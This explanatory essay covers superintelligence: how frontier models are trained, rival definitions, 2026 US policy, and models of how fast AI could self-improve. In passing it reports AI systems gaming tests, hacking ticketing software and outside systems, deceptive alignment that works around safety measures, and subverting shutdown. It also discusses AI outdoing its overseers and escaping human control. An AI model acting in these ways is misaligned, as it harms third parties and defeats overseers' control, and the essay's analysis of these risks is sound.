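# Superintelligence: the race to build it and what a safe transition would require

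## What is being built, and who is building it?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or simply superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, and some computer scientists doubt that present methods can produce it. But several companies in the United States and China say they aim to build it, and the leaders of some of them warn that it could be catastrophic.

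Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ranks below superintelligence, is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. A fair example would be a single system that could prepare a company's tax return, draft its patent application and check the load calculations for its new warehouse, each as well as a competent professional. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more capable than a large organisation of people, though competing definitions set different thresholds.

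The word now also has an official American meaning that has little to do with any of this. In an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Donald Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". Legal definitions did not change, as Dickey noted the next day in *AI by any other name?*, so a federal "super intelligence" programme may involve only a chatbot. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the term still usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability elsewhere.

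### How a frontier model is made

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Each model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function made of layers of simple processing nodes. The strengths of the connections between nodes are called weights, and they are set by a training program rather than by hand. The program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its output is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. Two of them, pretraining and post-training, produce the model.

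In pretraining, the developer trains the network on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, often with images and audio as well. For text, the task is always the same. The network takes in a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If it gave the token that actually comes next probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks towards zero. The average penalty over a large sample of text is the pretraining loss. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is the same measure on a more readable scale. Lower is better for both. A network that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

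Internet text covers most of what people write about, so a network has to learn a good deal of grammar, chemistry, law and programming to keep getting better at predicting it. Training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. This makes it a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with an answer or with three more questions in the same style.

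Developers then put the base model through post-training. They often start with examples of the behavior they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. People can supply the scores by comparing answers, and developers use these comparisons to make a model polite, useful and unwilling to help with certain requests. For mathematics and code, a program can do the scoring by checking answers against known results or running tests on the software. Training of this kind helped produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributed a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computing power when the model is used; earlier progress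 had come largely from bigger models and more data.

The model described so far can only turn input into output. An agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a computer, to reach a goal. To make one, developers wrap the model in software ("scaffolding") that passes its output to a web browser or a command line and feeds the result back in. If someone asks an agent to find out why a website is slow, for example, the model proposes a command, the scaffolding runs it, and the model uses the result to propose another. This continues until the site loads quickly or the agent stops trying. Agents are useful because nobody has to approve each step, but this also adds risk, since an agent can do damage before anyone notices a mistake.

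AI systems became much more capable during 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which rests on evidence from before December 2025, lists independent multi-day projects and mathematics that needs new insight among the things most experts thought AI could not do. Both entries are out of date. Genewein and colleagues point to runs in which AI systems proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force (the forced Navier–Stokes problem), and generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. In other runs, AI systems translated a 500,000-line body of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks, or found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that let a user with limited access gain more, and drafted the repairs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*,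 from September, classes Astra as the company's first model to reach a "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. All of this work is done on a computer, and the most impressive runs are still expensive.

### Alignment and misalignment

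Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour scores well, but the score only approximates what the developer wants. For example, a model that tampers with the tests earns full marks for faulty code if the scoring program does not detect the tampering. Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is any difference between the two.

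Google DeepMind (2025) gives an example of an AI system that does what a person literally asked for in a way the person would never have wanted. Asked to book seats for a film, the system hacks into the ticketing software and takes seats that other people already occupy. An aligned system would report that the showing is full and offer a later one. Google DeepMind distinguishes this failure from "deceptive alignment", in which a system registers that its goals differ from its instructions and deliberately works around the safety measures meant to stop it.

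*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That account alone does not establish whether misaligned goals, careless instructions or weak containment caused the hacking, and each would require a different remedy.

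### Training, internal deployment and release

A model can do a lot of work before any customer sees it. During training and research, it runs in the developer's test environments. Internal deployment begins when people inside the company start using it, for instance to write software or help with the next round of AI research. Public release, if it happens, comes later and takes one of two forms. Users of a closed model send requests to the company's servers, and the company can change or withdraw the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights. Nobody can recall them afterwards, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

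OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different precautions for each stage: containment in isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale" once outsiders have access.

Outsiders can examine a released model. They know much less about the earlier stages, and least of all about models that a company uses only internally, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. Pressure to examine development and internal use is growing. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards should cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. The British government's AI Security Institute argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier,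 "during AI development itself". The point has some force for superintelligence, because the first such system would presumably exist inside a company for a while before the public could use it, and rules that apply only at release would not cover that period.

### The developers and their stated goals

On the day of the renaming order, six American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, also signed a one-page White House accord on self-regulation, which Basu describes as deliberately light-touch. Nvidia's main business is designing AI chips. The other five train large models, including OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Grok from xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Microsoft, long OpenAI's main backer, now also builds its own models.

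In China the leading developers include Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu AI (GLM), Tencent (Hunyuan) and ByteDance (Doubao). Several of them release their best models with open weights. A lagging developer can partly catch up by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation shortens the time that any one company is the only one with a given ability, but it cannot advance the frontier by itself because it requires a stronger model to learn from.

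Not all of these companies name superintelligence as their goal. Meta and Microsoft are the most explicit. Meta renamed its AI research arm to stress superintelligence, and Microsoft set up a team under Mustafa Suleyman to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. Safe Superintelligence, a smaller American company that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped start in 2024, has the goal in its name. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and superintelligence was the ultimate aim. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, speaks of AGI.

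OpenAI's official mission also concerns AGI, but its chief executive writes about superintelligence. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) treats it as a source of power that either a few companies or people at large will hold, and he prefers the latter. He had earlier written that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", and TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* notes that the 2026 document sounds much softer. Google DeepMind usually names AGI as its target, though *From AGI to ASI* shows that its researchers are already studying what might come after it. Anthropic tends to speak of "powerful" or "transformative" AI instead.

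These differences in wording probably matter less than they seem. A company can easily adopt or drop the term, and developers that avoid it train their models in much the same way as those that use it.

### How the goal took shape

The idea of superintelligence is older than any of the companies trying to build it. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first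 ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in his 1993 essay *The coming technological singularity*, along with Good's forecast that the machine would more probably than not be built in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but Good's argument does not depend on the date.

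Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, examined Good's proviso at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a system much more capable than people could pursue almost any goal, including one incompatible with human survival, and that its makers might get only one chance to set the goal properly. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book and judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. By then the subject was moving beyond philosophy. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Suleyman had founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems. Google bought the company in 2014. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and is a co-author of *From AGI to ASI*.

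OpenAI followed in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Musk and Sutskever, promised to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, free of any need to earn a return. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees led by Dario and Daniela Amodei set up Anthropic as an AI safety research company that would train large models so that it could study and steer them. All three laboratories began with a public purpose, and two gave safety or the common good as their stated reason for existing, but all three now compete to build the most capable model.

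Companies began talking openly about superintelligence in 2023. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They said the technology might pose an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, but defended building it partly by arguing that stopping it would be even harder and riskier. They also suggested an agreed limit on how fast AI capability could grow each year. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that by late November 2026 Altman and Brockman were calling on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent such systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

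Some critics, including the computer scientist Cal Newport, think the discussion rests on a fantasy. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He regards the hope that models will design their own successors as a rehash of Good's old idea. The mathematical results of 2026 make it harder to be confident that superintelligence is still far off, but proving theorems does not show that a machine can redesign itself, and the evidence so far leaves room for Newport's doubt on that point.

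Some AI developers and their senior staff have themselves warned about the risks. According to Basu, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI laboratories cannot deal with the risks alone, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. Good's proviso, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, is therefore still unresolved.

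## When does an AI system count as superintelligent?

Researchers define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human ability, but they disagree about whose ability it must exceed, on how many tasks and by how much. Some definitions used by lawmakers and officials do not require it to exceed human ability. These differences have practical consequences now that a bill in the US Congress would ban superintelligence under one definition.

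Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* is still the usual starting point. He applied the word to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Under this definition, it doesn't matter how the intellect works or whether it is conscious. It does have to be broad, so Bostrom ruled out the chess program Deep Fritz, which was clever only at chess.

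Bostrom described three forms that a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom estimated that an emulated brain running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom counted companies and scientific communities among today's collective intelligences, and thought that such groups do best on problems with parts that people can solve and check separately. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as humans are smarter than chimpanzees, which could not work out calculus even in a century. Bostrom thought that any of the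 three could eventually build the other two.

### Individuals or organisations

"Greatly exceeds" has no number attached. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind supplied some in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which ranks AI systems against adults who have the relevant skill. (A system's written English competes with that of people who can write English, not with everyone alive.)

| Level | Standard |
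|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equals or slightly beats an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms everyone |

Each level has a narrow version, for one task or a small set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is general level 5. In 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at general level 1, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was already at narrow level 5.

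These levels compare a system with one person at a time. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, the best that a large, well-coordinated group of experts could achieve on virtually all tasks. They do this partly to avoid arguing about what counts as one system, since a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies of a model working in parallel. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of experts spending ten years on one problem. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such groups in at most a tenth of the time. If the group had 20,000 experts, the system would have to do better in one year than they did in 200,000 person-years of work.

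The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, the standard would rise whenever people acquired better tools, and in the extreme case the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem for them. Genewein and colleagues also considered a test under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to its performance. They chose not to use it, partly because it would be even harder to meet.

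These standards are far apart. A system that matched human experts at everything, but surpassed them at nothing, would already be unlike any person who has ever lived. Genewein and colleagues concede that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but it falls short of both their definition and level 5. People who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive may be using different standards.

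### Legg and Hutter's formula

Genewein and colleagues can tolerate a blurred line between AGI and superintelligence because they place both on a continuous scale. Two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had proposed that scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It scores an agent by how well it does, on a weighted average, in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

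- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything it has observed so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A maze could be one, and so could a chess match or a simulated economy.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
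- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. An agent therefore can't earn a high score by mastering a single complicated game. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score across all environments, though a specialised program can beat it in a particular one. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, updates the probability of each as observations come in, and plans for all of them, weighted by probability.

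Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute the complexity, K, of every environment. If one could, a short program could use it to search through the environments in order and generate the first whose complexity exceeded a million bits. But that search program would itself be far shorter than a million bits, so the environment's complexity would be below a million, which is a contradiction. In practice, showing that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run for ever, but there is no general way to tell that they will never finish.

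Legg and Joel Veness built a rough substitute for the formula in 2011. They generated random programs, favoring short ones, and ran learning agents on them for a limited time. This works for small agents but has the same deeper problem as the formula, which is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of language can make almost any agent look clever or stupid. The formula also ignores speed. It sets no limit on how long an agent can take over each turn, so a machine that answers in a second scores the same as one that gives the same answer in a century. The formula supports the argument that "more intelligent than people" can have a precise meaning, but it can't be used to decide whether next year's model qualifies.

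### A finite test

A test that anyone can run has to use a finite list of tasks. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) sorts tasks into families and sets a quality threshold for each. A system covers a family if its average score on it reaches the threshold, and its generality is the share of families it covers, rescaled in a final step. A system that covers 17 of 20 families has a share of 0.85 before rescaling.

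Chojecki combines generality with nine other measures, including planning depth, memory and economic output, in a weighted geometric mean, which penalizes uneven performance. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 on nine measures and 0.01 on the tenth gets 0.57, where an ordinary average would give 0.81. However, each measure is capped at 1, which may represent the performance of an expert team, so two systems can both score 1 even if one is far better. To detect superintelligence, an evaluator has to go back to the uncapped results and set how far the system must beat the best people and in what share of the families.

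Neither number follows from the mathematics. A 10% margin means little on a test where the best people already score 95%, and whoever chooses the families decides what "nearly all intellectual work" includes. Chojecki's placements of present-day systems come from synthetic experiments, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about real models.

### Two official definitions

Trump's renaming order, Executive Order 14434, uses "Super Intelligence" much more loosely than researchers do. The term now covers everything federal law already called artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set, including an email spam filter. Giella quotes the White House's reason, that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly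 that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his social media followers, who preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence" by 65% in more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), notes that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants still use the old term, and that federal terminology may diverge from state laws and industry standards. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has already ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Trump's order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition to Congress. Giella reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects Congress to reserve the term for models that reach or come close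 to the "high bar" of superintelligence. If Congress did adopt the order's meaning, a statute about superintelligence would apply to nearly all software that learns from data.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence in two ways, according to their summary. An AI system counts if its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also counts if it is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

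The Act covers systems that "match" people across a broad range of work. Most researchers call such a system AGI, so the Act would ban AGI under the name of superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. That definition is closer to ordinary usage, and a ban based on it would permit more systems. The Act's "a broad range" is also a weaker condition than Bostrom's "virtually all".

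The bill also covers systems with "precursor" traits, meaning warning signs that a system may be on the way to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The dangerous capabilities that Sanders and Casar want a new federal agency to have removed include subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, and OpenAI's models have reportedly already hacked outside systems. A list that today's models satisfy is plainly wrong as a definition of superintelligence, but it could still work as a list of warning signs, which have to appear before superintelligence does.

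### Four hard cases

The table applies these definitions to four cases. In the copied-worker case, software reproduces an ordinary employee's abilities and runs a thousand times faster than the employee.

| | Bostrom | Morris and colleagues, general level 5 | Genewein and colleagues | The Act | The renaming order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Large company | No | No | No | No | No |
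| A thousand fast copies of an average worker | Speed form only | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| The Navier–Stokes agents | No | No | No | Arguable | Yes |

The chess engine beats every human player but can do nothing else, which puts it at narrow level 5. In Legg and Hutter's sum, chess is one of infinitely many environments and has a tiny weight because it is complicated.

A large company can design a jet engine, which no single person can do. But in a 1998 essay, Bostrom wrote that companies are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do some things worse than one person does, such as holding a real-time conversation. His later definition of collective superintelligence also excludes existing companies, because it requires a system to outstrip every system that already exists. Genewein and colleagues treat a large company as roughly the standard that a superintelligence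 must beat.

The definitions differ most on the copied workers. Each does what a human mind can do at a thousand times the speed, which fits Bostrom's speed form. Together they would get through as much routine work as a million employees. But an average worker given a thousand years might still not find a proof that takes unusual insight, and a thousand such workers might all get stuck at the same point. They would beat everyone on tasks where time is short, but few specialists on tasks that need originality. They fall well short of level 5 and of a standard based on groups of experts. The Act would probably still cover them, since they match ordinary human performance across a broad range of tasks. I think a safety law should cover them, though calling them superintelligent seems odd.

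The last case is real. In September 2026 OpenAI published the proof about fluid flow under an outside force, which settled the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. About 10,000 AI agents found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Together the agents ran for about 880,000 hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each, though an agent and a person do different amounts of work in an hour.

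On this one problem, the run may well meet the standard that Genewein and colleagues set. Mathematicians had failed to solve it for decades, and the agents needed less than four days. But tens of thousands of experts have never worked on it together for ten years, so the comparison remains a guess. It is also unclear how much of the idea came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). People working with AI could evidently still add something in the field where the agents had done best, which is relevant to the stricter test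 that Genewein and colleagues set aside.

Whoever deserves credit for it, a proof in one branch of mathematics is not superhuman performance in virtually all domains. The model behind the agents can do other things, so the Act's clause about easily modified systems might cover it. But no AI system known in 2026 meets the definitions of Bostrom, Morris and colleagues or Genewein and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues hold that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for AGI, and still have clear limitations in continual learning, robust planning and handling very large amounts of material at once.

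### Is intelligence one quantity?

All these definitions assume that one system can be more intelligent than another, and some critics deny that this comparison makes sense. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. His argument has some merit. People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, which is why a single figure such as IQ predicts anything, but machines need not follow this pattern, as the chess engine shows. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may have jagged abilities, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Chojecki describes a rival definition of AGI that scores each of several mental abilities separately, such as reasoning and working memory, so that strength in one can't hide a severe weakness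 in another.

But intelligence can have many dimensions and still allow a ranking. A system that beats people on every dimension ranks higher however the dimensions are weighted, and Bostrom's "virtually all domains" is close to that condition. The objection has more force when each side leads on some dimensions. Even then, Kelly's reasoning would imply that people are not smarter than gorillas and that gorillas have nothing to fear from us, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in *Human Compatible* (2019).

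The argument that advanced AI could be dangerous requires only that a system can outdo its overseers at the things that matter in a conflict: finding flaws in software, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, and planning over months. It doesn't depend on a full ranking or on unrelated skills such as writing poetry. The second part of the Act's definition takes this approach, since it refers to what a system could do to humanity and leaves out general intelligence.

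I think the reply succeeds, but it makes the word "superintelligence" somewhat less useful. If particular abilities create the danger, a system could become dangerous long before it met Bostrom's definition. Astra is far from outperforming people at virtually everything, yet OpenAI already rates it "Critical" in cybersecurity. Limiting intelligence in general, as Altman and Brockman propose, also requires a measurable proxy for it, and pretraining loss is one candidate.

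## How quickly could AI go from human level to far beyond it?

Estimates of the time from AGI to superintelligence run from less than a year to many decades. Most of the disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. If it is strong enough, progress speeds up after AGI. If each new idea takes much more research than the last, progress slows down however many AI researchers there are. Until 2026, people argued about this mainly with economic models and historical comparisons. Some direct evidence is now available from inside a frontier developer, but the company has kept most of the best evidence secret.

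### Four routes and their obstacles

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could train larger versions of an AGI with more computing power and give them longer to reason. They could discover a fundamentally different way of building AI. A large collective of agents, none smarter than a person, could together outperform any human organisation. Or AGI systems could take over AI research and improve themselves. Several of these could happen at once, and self-improvement would help with the rest, since automated researchers could look for new ways to build AI or better ways to coordinate agents. A weak form of self-improvement is plausibly under way already, because reasoning models can write or select training data for their successors.

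Each route has obstacles, which Genewein and colleagues call frictions. High-quality training data could run out, although models may be able to generate more by acting in simulations and in the real world. Investors may not keep raising their spending at the recent rate. More capable models may need much more computing power to run, and developers may use new capacity for research or simulations instead of running more copies of a model. Some tasks may still need people, which would delay everything that depends on those tasks. Current methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, exponential growth in computing power produces only steady progress. Genewein and colleagues treat whether these frictions are negligible or severe as an open research question.

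### Growth in effective compute

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. A developer that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms can train the same model on half as many chips, or use all its chips as though it had bought as many again. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates:

1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (algorithmic efficiency) = 11.25

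They round this down to ten. Ten years of growth at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

The three rates are not equally certain. Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, but the figure for spending covers only the last decade. The figure for algorithms comes partly from image recognition, where the computation needed to match AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year. Newer work on modern AI models estimates the gain at about sixfold a year, which would raise the product of the three rates to 22.5.

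Spending growth is the least likely of these rates to last. Even starting from $100 billion a year, ten more years of growth at 2.5 times a year would take annual spending above $950 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues therefore also work out what happens if spending stalls. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given run at least fourfold each year, so one that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Cheaper runs alone would not produce superintelligence, but almost anyone could then afford a run like the one that settled the forced Navier–Stokes problem.

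Effective compute is an input, and its link to ability is loose. The calculation also assumes constant growth rates, and self-improvement would change them.

### The model of a software explosion

Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so the fastest kind of self-improvement would not require new ones. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, through software, chip technology and chip production. Only the software loop can run on the chips a company already has. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines that loop, assuming that AI does all AI research.

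The outcome depends mainly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research ever done on the problem, so each doubling of it takes more work than the one before.

Suppose that the hardware is fixed. To double software efficiency once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each further doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as much AI labour, which halves the time that a given amount of research takes. Combining the two effects gives the length of each doubling relative to the previous one:

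2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, the exponent is about −0.17 and the ratio is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. If r is 0.7, the exponent is about 0.43 and the ratio is about 1.35, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The dividing line is r = 1, where every doubling takes the same time. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months.

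| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. If r stays at 1.2, the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into about four years and seven months. This growth is hyperbolic, and the point where it becomes infinite is the mathematical "singularity". No real system reaches that point. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions normally bend such curves into an S shape long before then, but nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

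Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They also add the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the physical limits of software to the model. They estimate a chance of about 60% that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one. Their results are not fully independent of Eth and Davidson's, because both papers rely heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Those estimates compare past research effort with past gains in several kinds of software, and the one for the chess program Stockfish is slightly below 1. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 covers both the first and last rows of the table, so we can use the model to work out what an explosion would require, but not whether one would happen.

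### How long a task can AI do?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

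An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds, on average, about half the time at tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people, and their chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would need less.

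In METR's original data, covering 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older rate. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend lasted another year, they would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

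ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. How much the models improve can therefore vary greatly even when the doubling time is steady.

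Most of the tasks also have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Models did worse on the tasks requiring judgement that METR added in its update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good evaluations is representative of AI research, so this failure is directly relevant to whether models could run the whole loop.

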